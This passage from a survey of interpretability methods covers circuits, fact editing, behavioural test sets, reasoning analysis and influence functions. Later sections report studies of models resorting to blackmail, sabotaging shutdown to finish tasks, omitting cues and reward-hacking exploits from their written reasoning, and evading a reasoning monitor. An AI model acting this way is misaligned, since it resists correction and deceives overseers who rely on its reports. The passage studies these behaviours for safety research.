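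The encoder kept learning during the pruning, so the surviving heads could take over work from the others. The experiment therefore shows that a translation system can manage with ten heads, but not that the other 38 did nothing in the original. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from already trained models at test time, so the models had no chance to relearn. They too could remove a large share of the heads with little loss, and they reduced some layers to a single head. The simplified mathematical model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) also has dispensable heads. If the data contain F hidden features, the model needs about one head per feature, so roughly H − F of its H heads are dispensable. It isn't clear how to count such features in real language.

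### Erasing a property with amnesic probing

Deleting a head removes everything it contributes. Elazar and colleagues (2021) wanted to remove a single property, such as part of speech, and keep the rest of the hidden state. Their method, amnesic probing, starts with an ordinary linear probe. If u is the direction the probe uses, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·u)u

has no component along u. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so they trained a new probe on h′, removed its direction too, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. They then let the network continue from the altered state and measured how much worse it predicted words.

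Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property. This was direct evidence for the main worry about probing. Removing many directions damages a hidden state whatever they represent, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Even with this control, the erased directions may contain other information correlated with the property, such as word frequency in the case of part of speech.

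### Causal mediation analysis

Copying an activation from another input avoids some of this damage, since the network produced the new value. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used such copies to study gender bias in GPT-2, adapting a method from the statistics of cause and effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin affects their illness. The drug then has an indirect effect through the aspirin as well as a direct one. The aspirin is called the mediator, and in a network the mediator is an internal component. Networks are easier to study than patients because researchers can run the same sentence with and without an intervention.

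For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured y, the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". They then replaced "nurse" with "man". The effects are proportional changes in y:

- Total effect: y(man) / y(nurse) − 1.
- Indirect effect: change only the mediator to its "man" value, keep "nurse" in the prompt, and compute the same proportional change.
- Direct effect: change the prompt to "man", but hold the mediator at its "nurse" value.

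Here is an example with made-up numbers:

| Word in the prompt | Value of the mediator | Ratio of "he" to "she" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | from "nurse" | 0.25 | Baseline |
| man | from "man" | 8 | Total: 8/0.25 − 1 = 31 |
| nurse | from "man" | 0.5 | Indirect: 0.5/0.25 − 1 = 1 |
| man | from "nurse" | 7 | Direct: 7/0.25 − 1 = 27 |

Changing the mediator alone doubles the ratio, but most of the effect does not pass through it. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to 31 because in a non-linear network the effect of one component can depend on the values of the others. In Vig and colleagues' actual example, the ratio rose from 0.14 to 13.1, a total effect of 92.6.

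They used this prompt to study neurons. To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and recorded how the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities changed. They then gave individual heads the attention weights from the "he" sentence.

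A few heads in the middle layers had most of the effect. In GPT-2 Small, changing ten well-chosen heads had as much effect as changing all 144. One of the three most influential heads attended directly to the stereotypical candidate, here the nurse. An earlier study had linked that head to working out what pronouns refer to. The other two autoregressive models tested showed similar patterns. The results for BERT and related models were mixed, and depended partly on how the researchers scored the continuations.

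By contrast, the effects of changing each neuron of GPT-2 Small separately added up to only 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed nearly all of this effect. Changing the top 4% of neurons, many of them in the word embeddings and the first layer, was enough to match the full effect.

The "nurse" experiment is weaker evidence about bias than the name of the measure suggests. An unbiased model could give "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" but still prefer "he" by 8 to 1 after "man". Its total effect would then be 8/1 − 1 = 7, just because it had learned what "man" means. The experiment with heads doesn't have this problem, since "he" and "she" should make no difference to whether the nurse or the farmer is screaming. In that experiment, the total effect rose from 0.12 in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 1.05 in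 the largest, and was 0.07 in an untrained network.

### From important heads to a complete circuit

Mediation analysis shows which heads matter, but reveals little about what they compute or how they work together. Vig and colleagues suggested measuring effects along specific paths through the network as a next step. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* for the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". All five authors were affiliated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the study is a standard example of mechanistic work.

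They introduced a technique called path patching, which they described as a generalisation of the earlier mediation analysis. Suppose head A affects the output both directly and through head B. Ordinary patching of A measures both effects together. Path patching changes only what B receives from A, and leaves A's other connections alone. Wang and colleagues took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the clue about which name has already appeared twice. They started at the output and worked backwards, and found 26 heads that together carry out roughly this algorithm:

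1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and pass on the position of its first occurrence.
2. Other heads use this information to reduce attention to "John".
3. A third group attends to the remaining name, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

They also proposed three tests of the whole circuit. They replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation and measured performance as the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect names, averaged over many sentences.

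- Faithfulness: the circuit alone should perform about as well as the model. The model's average difference was 3.56, and the circuit reached 87% of that.
- Completeness: if researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a targeted search found sets for which the gap was up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score.
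- Minimality: every head in the circuit should make a difference under some condition. All of them did, though some contributed as little as 1%.

The completeness failure is serious because it means the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. A smaller circuit, without several of the 26 heads, matched the full model's average performance even more closely, so a high faithfulness score isn't enough to choose between explanations. Wang and colleagues also left the transformer's other main components, its MLP layers, intact when testing the circuit. Removing most of these layers one at a time did little harm, but the model failed when all of them after the first were removed together.

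The explanation did make a useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of these cases, compared with 0.7% normally. They admitted that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

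Wang and colleagues therefore added to earlier interventions on language models by following a chain of heads from the output back towards the input, proposing a role for each group, and testing whether the chain was complete. To get this detail, they studied a much narrower task, with sentences from 15 templates. Even on this task, the success rate depends on how success is defined. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 80%. For the second figure, the right name presumably has to beat every other word, not just the other name.

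### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name, the model's score fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The team studied eight of these backup heads, some of which had behaved quite differently before the intervention.

This is a problem for any experiment that removes a component and measures the damage. A small drop in performance may mean that the component did nothing, or that it did important work that another part can take over. The head-pruning results are ambiguous in the same way, even when researchers don't retrain the model. Removing several components together is a partial remedy, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

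Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But McGrath and colleagues (2023) later found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause, though it may contribute.

### Locating and editing facts

For knowledge about the world, researchers went a step further and changed a model's weights permanently. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a model stores facts such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". They first used a form of mediation analysis that they called causal tracing:

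1. Run the model normally and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, and see how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At this position, MLP layers had a much larger effect than attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, and that attention later moves this information to the end of the sentence.

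To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the weight table W in one MLP layer as a memory in which a key k, representing the subject, retrieves a value v = Wk, representing what the model knows about it. To insert a new fact, ROME computes a key k* for the subject and searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the weights to

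W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying both sides by k* cancels the fraction and leaves W′k* = v*, so the new key retrieves the new value exactly. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys the layer normally receives and helps keep the change from disturbing other memories.

The test set, CounterFact, contains false facts for the model to learn. The table gives the share of cases in which GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer, did so for rewordings, and still gave the right answer for similar subjects (all in per cent):

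| Editing method | New fact | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After ROME edited the model to associate the physicist Pierre Curie with medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but it didn't place another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine. The edit applies in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a request for a landmark in Seattle. Human raters also found the edited model's text somewhat less fluent than text generated after limited fine-tuning.

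Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the same location they had identified with causal tracing. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this agreement held for individual facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each at several layers. Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that people usually edit, but the tracing results were almost no help in predicting where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results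 and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

The two results are compatible. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and early-to-middle layers can do well on average in both tests even if tracing doesn't show where to edit a particular fact. ROME also succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This can only be part of the explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and measures of success. They also tried erasing facts and strengthening existing ones, for which location should matter more. Across all the variants, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variation.

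They suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and only some of them do. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because it may correctly show where a normal run carries the information, which is different from where an engineer can best change it. However, a successful edit at some location is poor evidence that the fact was stored there, and many earlier studies had used such edits to confirm their results.

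Later editing methods, including MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit, still build on the finding about early and middle layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) used causal tracing to justify applying these methods to a small two-layer model. Tracing gave the first MLP layer a higher score than the second, so the researchers edited the first. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, a higher tracing score isn't a good reason by itself to edit a layer. Trying the edit in each layer would have been a more direct way to choose.

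### Causal abstraction as a stricter test

Most of these experiments measure whether a component changes the output. Causal abstraction also requires the output to change in the way a proposed algorithm predicts. The algorithm is a simpler causal model of the network, and it is faithful if matching interventions on the two have matching results. Researchers assign each intermediate variable of the algorithm to a part of the network, then copy that part's activation from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. This is an interchange intervention, the same operation as activation patching. They then make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs match.

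Suppose that, in the algorithm for completing sentences with a name, some heads represent whether the first or second name is repeated. The base is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the second name is repeated. The source is "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a book to", where the first is repeated. If the variable takes its value from the source, the algorithm rules out Mary and answers "John". Copying the heads' output from the source to the base should make the network answer "John" too. If the heads passed on the name "Anna" instead of a position, copying their output would give the network no reason to prefer John to Mary.

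Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on part of their circuit. Changing the position information from the heads that detect repetition had at least 88% of the effect of patching the heads that receive it. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. This supports the claim that the detecting heads mainly pass on the name's position, whereas deleting them would only have shown that they were important.

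Geiger and colleagues had developed interchange interventions before this, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Since an elm is a kind of tree, "She has an elm" implies "She has a tree", but negation reverses the direction, so "She doesn't have a tree" implies "She doesn't have an elm". In 2020 they tested whether a BERT model represented the relation between two such words as a separate variable and then reversed it under negation, and found a partial match. In 2021 they compared networks with a larger algorithm that builds up its answer from the parts of a sentence. A BERT-based model matched much of the algorithm's structure, and a simpler network did not. The models were real, but the researchers had generated the sentences for the second study from a known logical system, so they started with a good candidate algorithm, which researchers don't have for most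 practical tasks.

The test can also be too easy to pass. An algorithm with no intermediate variables matches any network that gives the same answers, but explains nothing about the network's internals. And if researchers search through enough ways of assigning variables to combinations of neurons, they may find a match by chance, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. A match is most convincing when the algorithm is detailed and the match holds on inputs not used in the search.

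### Why the technique doesn't separate the traditions

Vig and colleagues, Meng and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all copied activations between runs to measure a causal effect, so a division by technique would group them together. Both later teams cite Vig and colleagues for the method. Yonatan Belinkov, who comes from language processing, co-authored the neuron-control study, the gender-bias study and the ROME paper, and people have disagreed about whether ROME is mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that recent mechanistic work rarely mentions causality, although their narrow technical definition of "mechanistic" requires it.

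*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Belinkov and a researcher at Anthropic, organises the field by the kind of component researchers change and how they search for it. This makes it easier to compare the evidence from the two communities' neuron studies. This scheme doesn't capture the difference in purpose between the gender-bias study and the name-completion study. The gender-bias team wanted to know which parts of several models transmit a bias that matters to users, and could leave the computation unexplained. The name-completion team wanted to explain a whole computation, and chose a behaviour simple enough to make that possible.

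## Explaining behaviour without analysing the hidden states

Patching an activation requires access to a network's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Researchers can also investigate a model by changing its test sentences, its prompt, the reasoning it writes before answering, or its training data. Most of this work is what Google DeepMind calls black-box interpretability. Influence functions, which trace a behaviour back to training examples, are an exception because they need the model's weights.

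### Test sentences that separate a rule from a shortcut

An English verb agrees with its subject, so "The keys to the cabinet" has to continue with a plural verb such as "are". A program that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong and most others right, because the nearest noun is usually the subject. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used sentences like this one to test whether recurrent networks learn the rule. They cut off about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences just before a present-tense verb and trained a small network on 9% of them to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural.

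The network was wrong 0.83% of the time, but a version that saw only the common nouns in each sentence was wrong just 4.2% of the time, so most sentences were easy. Linzen and colleagues therefore sorted the test sentences by their number of "attractors", nouns such as "cabinet" between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, compared with 84% for the noun-only networks. The full network had evidently learned something about sentence structure, but not the complete rule, which works for any number of attractors.

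Language models trained only to predict the next word did much worse. A Google model with about a billion parameters, among the best of its time, gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one in 28.5% of sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction doesn't teach agreement well enough.

Later results contradicted that conclusion. According to *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), Gulordava and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks trained only on next-word prediction could handle agreement well in four languages. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes near-perfect results for BERT, even with several attractors, although BERT's task is easier because it also reads the words after the verb. A model that fails a test hasn't learned the rule, but another model might still learn it from the same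 kind of training.

#### A high score with the wrong rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence implies another. The models had learned the task from MNLI, a set of about 393,000 labelled sentence pairs. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually implies the second. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. A model could therefore do well by checking for shared words, without working out who did what to whom. This pair separates the two strategies:

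- The doctors visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctors.

Every word matches, so the shortcut gives the answer "implied", which is wrong. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates, half of which break the shortcut, and called the test set HANS. A BERT model trained on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test set, but on HANS its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut gave the right answer:

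| How the second sentence reuses the first | Example where the shortcut fails | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged or with gaps | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
| A complete clause | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

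BERT's accuracy was 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer. The six figures average about 55%, so the average alone would have looked like guessing and hidden the pattern. Crowd workers also found the sentences somewhat hard, getting 76% right, but their accuracy was about the same whether the correct answer was "implied" (75%) or "not implied" (77%).

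These results are stronger evidence that BERT does not use the correct rule than evidence of which wrong rule it uses. A model that only checked for shared words would fail on every pair in the last column. BERT was right on about half of the pairs in which the clause follows a word such as "if" or "unless", so it was also using some other information.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 examples in the style of HANS to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% in all six categories. The architecture could therefore do the task, but the original training data had provided little signal for learning it. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, though, the improvement didn't always extend to them. BERT got 0% on passive sentences with the answer "implied", probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the added passive sentences, which all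 had the opposite answer.

BERT's results on agreement suggest that it could already distinguish subjects from objects. If so, its hidden states contained the necessary information, but the classifier didn't use it, which is the problem that makes probing results hard to interpret.

### CheckList

HANS tests for shortcuts that its creators suspected in advance. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed a more general procedure, CheckList, for finding failures. All three creators of LIME worked on it. Users write down the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or recognising names, and write up to three kinds of test for each:

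- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not count as negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message shouldn't make its score more positive.

Templates turn each idea into hundreds of examples, and the second and third kinds of test don't need labelled data. Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to commercial sentiment classifiers from three companies in November 2019, and to BERT and its successor RoBERTa after training both on film reviews. The table shows failure rates in per cent:

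| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Changed opinion: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Replacing a place name changes the result | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
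| Adding an insult makes the score more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The standard test set for film reviews also contains sentences with negation, and BERT was right on 91.5% of those. A reader could not tell from that figure that BERT would fail so often when the negation came at the end.

Templates also make it easy to change one thing at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT question-answering model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. It wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the names, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. The grammar was identical, so the difference must come from the names, and the obvious explanation is that the model associates doctors with men.

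In a two-hour study, 18 people with experience in language processing looked for bugs in a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 significant bugs each. Those given a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those also given the template tools found 6.2, so most of the benefit came from the list. Each group had only six people, but the difference is large. A Microsoft team also found new bugs in its own well-tested product during a five-hour session.

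Passing a CheckList test is much weaker evidence than failing one. The commercial classifiers all rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that the classifiers could still be unfair, though not enough to fail such a simple test.

### Models that agree on a test but work differently

Models with similar scores on one test can perform very differently on another, though researchers often treat similar scores as a sign that models have learned similar things. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, starting from the same pretrained model. The copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but their scores on HANS pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through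 Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used grammatical features, while others came close to ignoring word order. The published HANS result for BERT therefore depended partly on which copy the researchers happened to train.

A better test revealed the difference in this case, but no test of behaviour can always do so. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of small network that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so that each network's complete behaviour is a single picture. One network drew a skull and came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved without a fixed goal. The other learned to draw the same skull by ordinary gradient training. Their outputs were the same for every input, but their neurons behaved very differently. The evolved network was close to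 having one component for each regularity in the picture, while the other split the same regularity among several components that also affected unrelated parts of the picture.

The difference showed in the output when the researchers varied the weights. Changes to the evolved network tended to alter the skull in meaningful ways, and changes to the other network did so much less. People who only want to predict a model's answers could ignore this difference, but it would matter to anyone planning to edit the model or train it further. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models are disorganised in a similar way, but their evidence comes from a toy task.

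### Using a model's written reasoning

Researchers can read a model's written reasoning for clues and test whether a particular sentence matters by rerunning the model from that point.

Suppose a model considers cheating in a game and writes, "Nobody will check this." To measure the sentence's effect, a researcher has the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. The researcher discards any run in the first set that begins with a sentence meaning the same thing. If the model cheats in 80% of runs with the sentence and 30% of the remaining runs without it, the sentence raises the rate of cheating by 50 percentage points. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) used this approach and found that sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had unusually large effects on the final answer.

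Rerunning the model has an advantage over rewriting its reasoning by hand, because the replacement is something the model could have written itself. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar and colleagues used reruns to study test scenarios in which models resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, which a reader would probably have taken as the motive, had little effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone.

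#### The shutdown experiments

A third option is to read the model's reasoning, form a hypothesis and test it by changing the prompt. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) did this for a behaviour reported by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Several models had interfered with the shutdown of their computer after being told it was about to happen. This looked like a drive for self-preservation.

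In Google DeepMind's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to fetch maths problems one at a time with a command and submit the answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. The team counted the model as compliant only if it used the command again immediately.

In its reasoning, the model often wrote that it had to finish the task, or at least save its progress. The team therefore suspected that the model was trying to reconcile two conflicting instructions. They ran each of these versions 1,000 times:

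| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Prompt warns of a possible shutdown and tells the model to comply | 84% |
| Prompt makes clear that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative. If the model were acting to preserve itself, it should have resisted most when threatened with replacement, and still resisted after finishing the maths. If it were acting only to complete its task, it would have had no reason to resist once the task was done or the prompt had told it to stop. The results fit the second explanation. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

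The 7% figure makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because it counts harmless actions such as submitting answers early as non-compliance. The clearer prompt also included an instruction to keep using the command, because in some runs the model had tried to comply by doing nothing. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% could therefore come from explaining how to comply rather than from settling which instruction had priority. The model also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, in 33% of non-compliant runs without the advance warning and 89% with it. If the model doubted the threat, its behaviour reveals little about how it would respond to a real one.

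A reader commenting on the study raised a more basic objection. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, the reader argued, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is already showing the reasoning that worries safety researchers. An explicit instruction may override that reasoning in one case without removing it. This is a fair point about the risk, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the model showed no sign of valuing survival for its own sake. Google DeepMind itself didn't rule out a mild preference for survival, and argued that this test is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

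In Palisade's own tests, firmer prompts reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models but didn't end it. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* lists these prompts in order of increasing firmness, and the last adds the line "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." The Google DeepMind team found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* later covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Several, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish a simple task. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which is surprising because developers normally put their most important instructions there. These results support the claim that wording matters a great deal, but a developer can't count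 on finding wording that works for every model.

#### How much the reasoning leaves out

The prompt changes were necessary because a model's written reasoning may omit what determined its answer. Researchers usually measure this by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with misleading cues. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was (A). The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models gave plausible reasons for their wrong answers that were unrelated to the cues. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

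Those models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models with such training mention cues significantly more often. But Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. They also trained a model in environments where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. It learned to do so almost every time, but in most of these environments it mentioned the exploit in less than 2% of cases.

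Hints are a hard test of written reasoning because a model can follow one without writing anything down. On a problem that takes many steps, the model may need the text to keep track of intermediate results, and a reader can then learn more from it. Written reasoning can therefore be informative despite low scores on hints, but those scores mean that the absence of a motive from the text is poor evidence that the motive played no part.

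Newer models aren't necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports lower "monitorability" than for GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor was less able to detect misconduct from the model's reasoning. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text, and took this as a sign that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, so a better-behaved model can still be harder to check. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

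### Tracing behaviour to the training data

Test sentences and written reasoning don't show where a model learned something. The direct way to find out whether one training example mattered is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for every example would take far too much computation, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining.

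Let L(z) be the model's loss on an example z, a number that is larger for worse predictions, and let n be the number of training examples. If one removes z, the loss on a test example changes by approximately

(1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The factors, from right to left, have these roles:

- ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes with each weight. It gives the direction in which the weights would move if z no longer held them in place.
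- H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, allows a large movement where the other examples barely constrain the weights and a small one where they constrain them tightly.
- ∇L(z_test) converts the movement of the weights into a change in the test loss.
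- 1/n is the share of z in the average training loss.

A positive result means that removing z would make the test prediction worse, so z had helped.

A model with a single weight θ shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose it predicts θ for every input, with loss ½(θ − z)², and its training data are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets θ to their mean, 3. For a test value of 5, ∇L(z_test) is 3 − 5 = −2. For the training example 6, ∇L(z) is 3 − 6 = −3. H is 1, so the estimated effect of removing the 6 is (1/3)(−2)(−3) = 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives θ = 1.5 and raises the test loss from 2 to 6.125, an increase of 4.125. The estimate has the right sign but is less than half the actual increase, because the formula assumes a small change and removing a third of the data is a large one. With thousands of examples, the error in this model would be tiny.

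Koh and Liang found very close agreement with retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network. They also tested the method on a realistic fault in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 young children from the training data, and three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then wrongly predicted readmission for many children in the test set. For one such child, those four training examples were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other, which identified the cause.

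#### Influence in large language models

For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to compute or store. Grosse and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, made the calculation feasible by replacing H with an approximation that treats each layer separately and breaks each layer's part of H into much smaller tables. They included only the weights in MLP layers. They also avoided computing a gradient for every training text, for example by first selecting texts that shared distinctive words with the query.

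One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential text shared the phrase "continue existing" but was otherwise irrelevant. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was about an AI with human-like emotions and an instinct to survive. Larger models seemed to draw on texts with related ideas, not just the same words. But a text's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order. ROME's edits to facts had a similar one-way effect.

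The estimates are harder to verify at this scale. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that a small change in the data leads to a nearby minimum, but neither assumption is reliable for a deep network. Basu and colleagues (2021) found that the accuracy of influence estimates varied widely with a network's depth and training settings. Bae and colleagues (2022) showed that in neural networks the estimates often disagree with the results of retraining. They found that the estimates match fairly well the effect of continuing training from the trained weights with less emphasis on one example, while penalising changes to the weights and to the other predictions. The estimates may therefore be good enough for finding texts related to an answer, but they don't establish that the model would have answered differently if it had not been trained on those texts.

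Retraining isn't a perfect standard either. The 100 copies of BERT had the same training data but still differed by up to 66 percentage points on one kind of sentence. Random variation of that size could easily hide the effect of a single document, so a fair comparison would need many models retrained with the document and many without it.

#### Finding exact matches

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is a much simpler tool that searches a model's training data for passages that match the output word for word. Barez and colleagues classify it as verbatim data attribution, as opposed to gradient-based methods. It finds the longest stretches of the output that appear in the data, keeps the ones with the least common words, and displays the documents that contain them. With an index of 4.6 trillion tokens, it returns results within seconds. It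 only works if the developer has made the training data available for searching, as the institute has for its OLMo models but most large AI companies have not.

An exact match is a fact about the data, whereas an influence score is an estimate. But a match isn't evidence that the document caused the output, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat it that way. The model might have produced the same words without that document, and the search would miss a document that taught it the same idea in different words. In one of their examples, the model gave the correct number of ways to choose 4 items from 10, and the same calculation was in its training data. It could have memorised the answer or worked it out. A researcher could test this by changing the numbers until the calculation no longer appears in the data, then checking whether the model still gets it right.

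## Testing explanations on people

Most of the tests described so far compare an explanation with the network. But a hospital that buys a diagnostic classifier needs to know whether its doctors make better decisions after seeing the explanations. Some researchers in the older tradition therefore treat an explanation as a message to a user and judge it by what the user can then do.

### Three levels of evaluation

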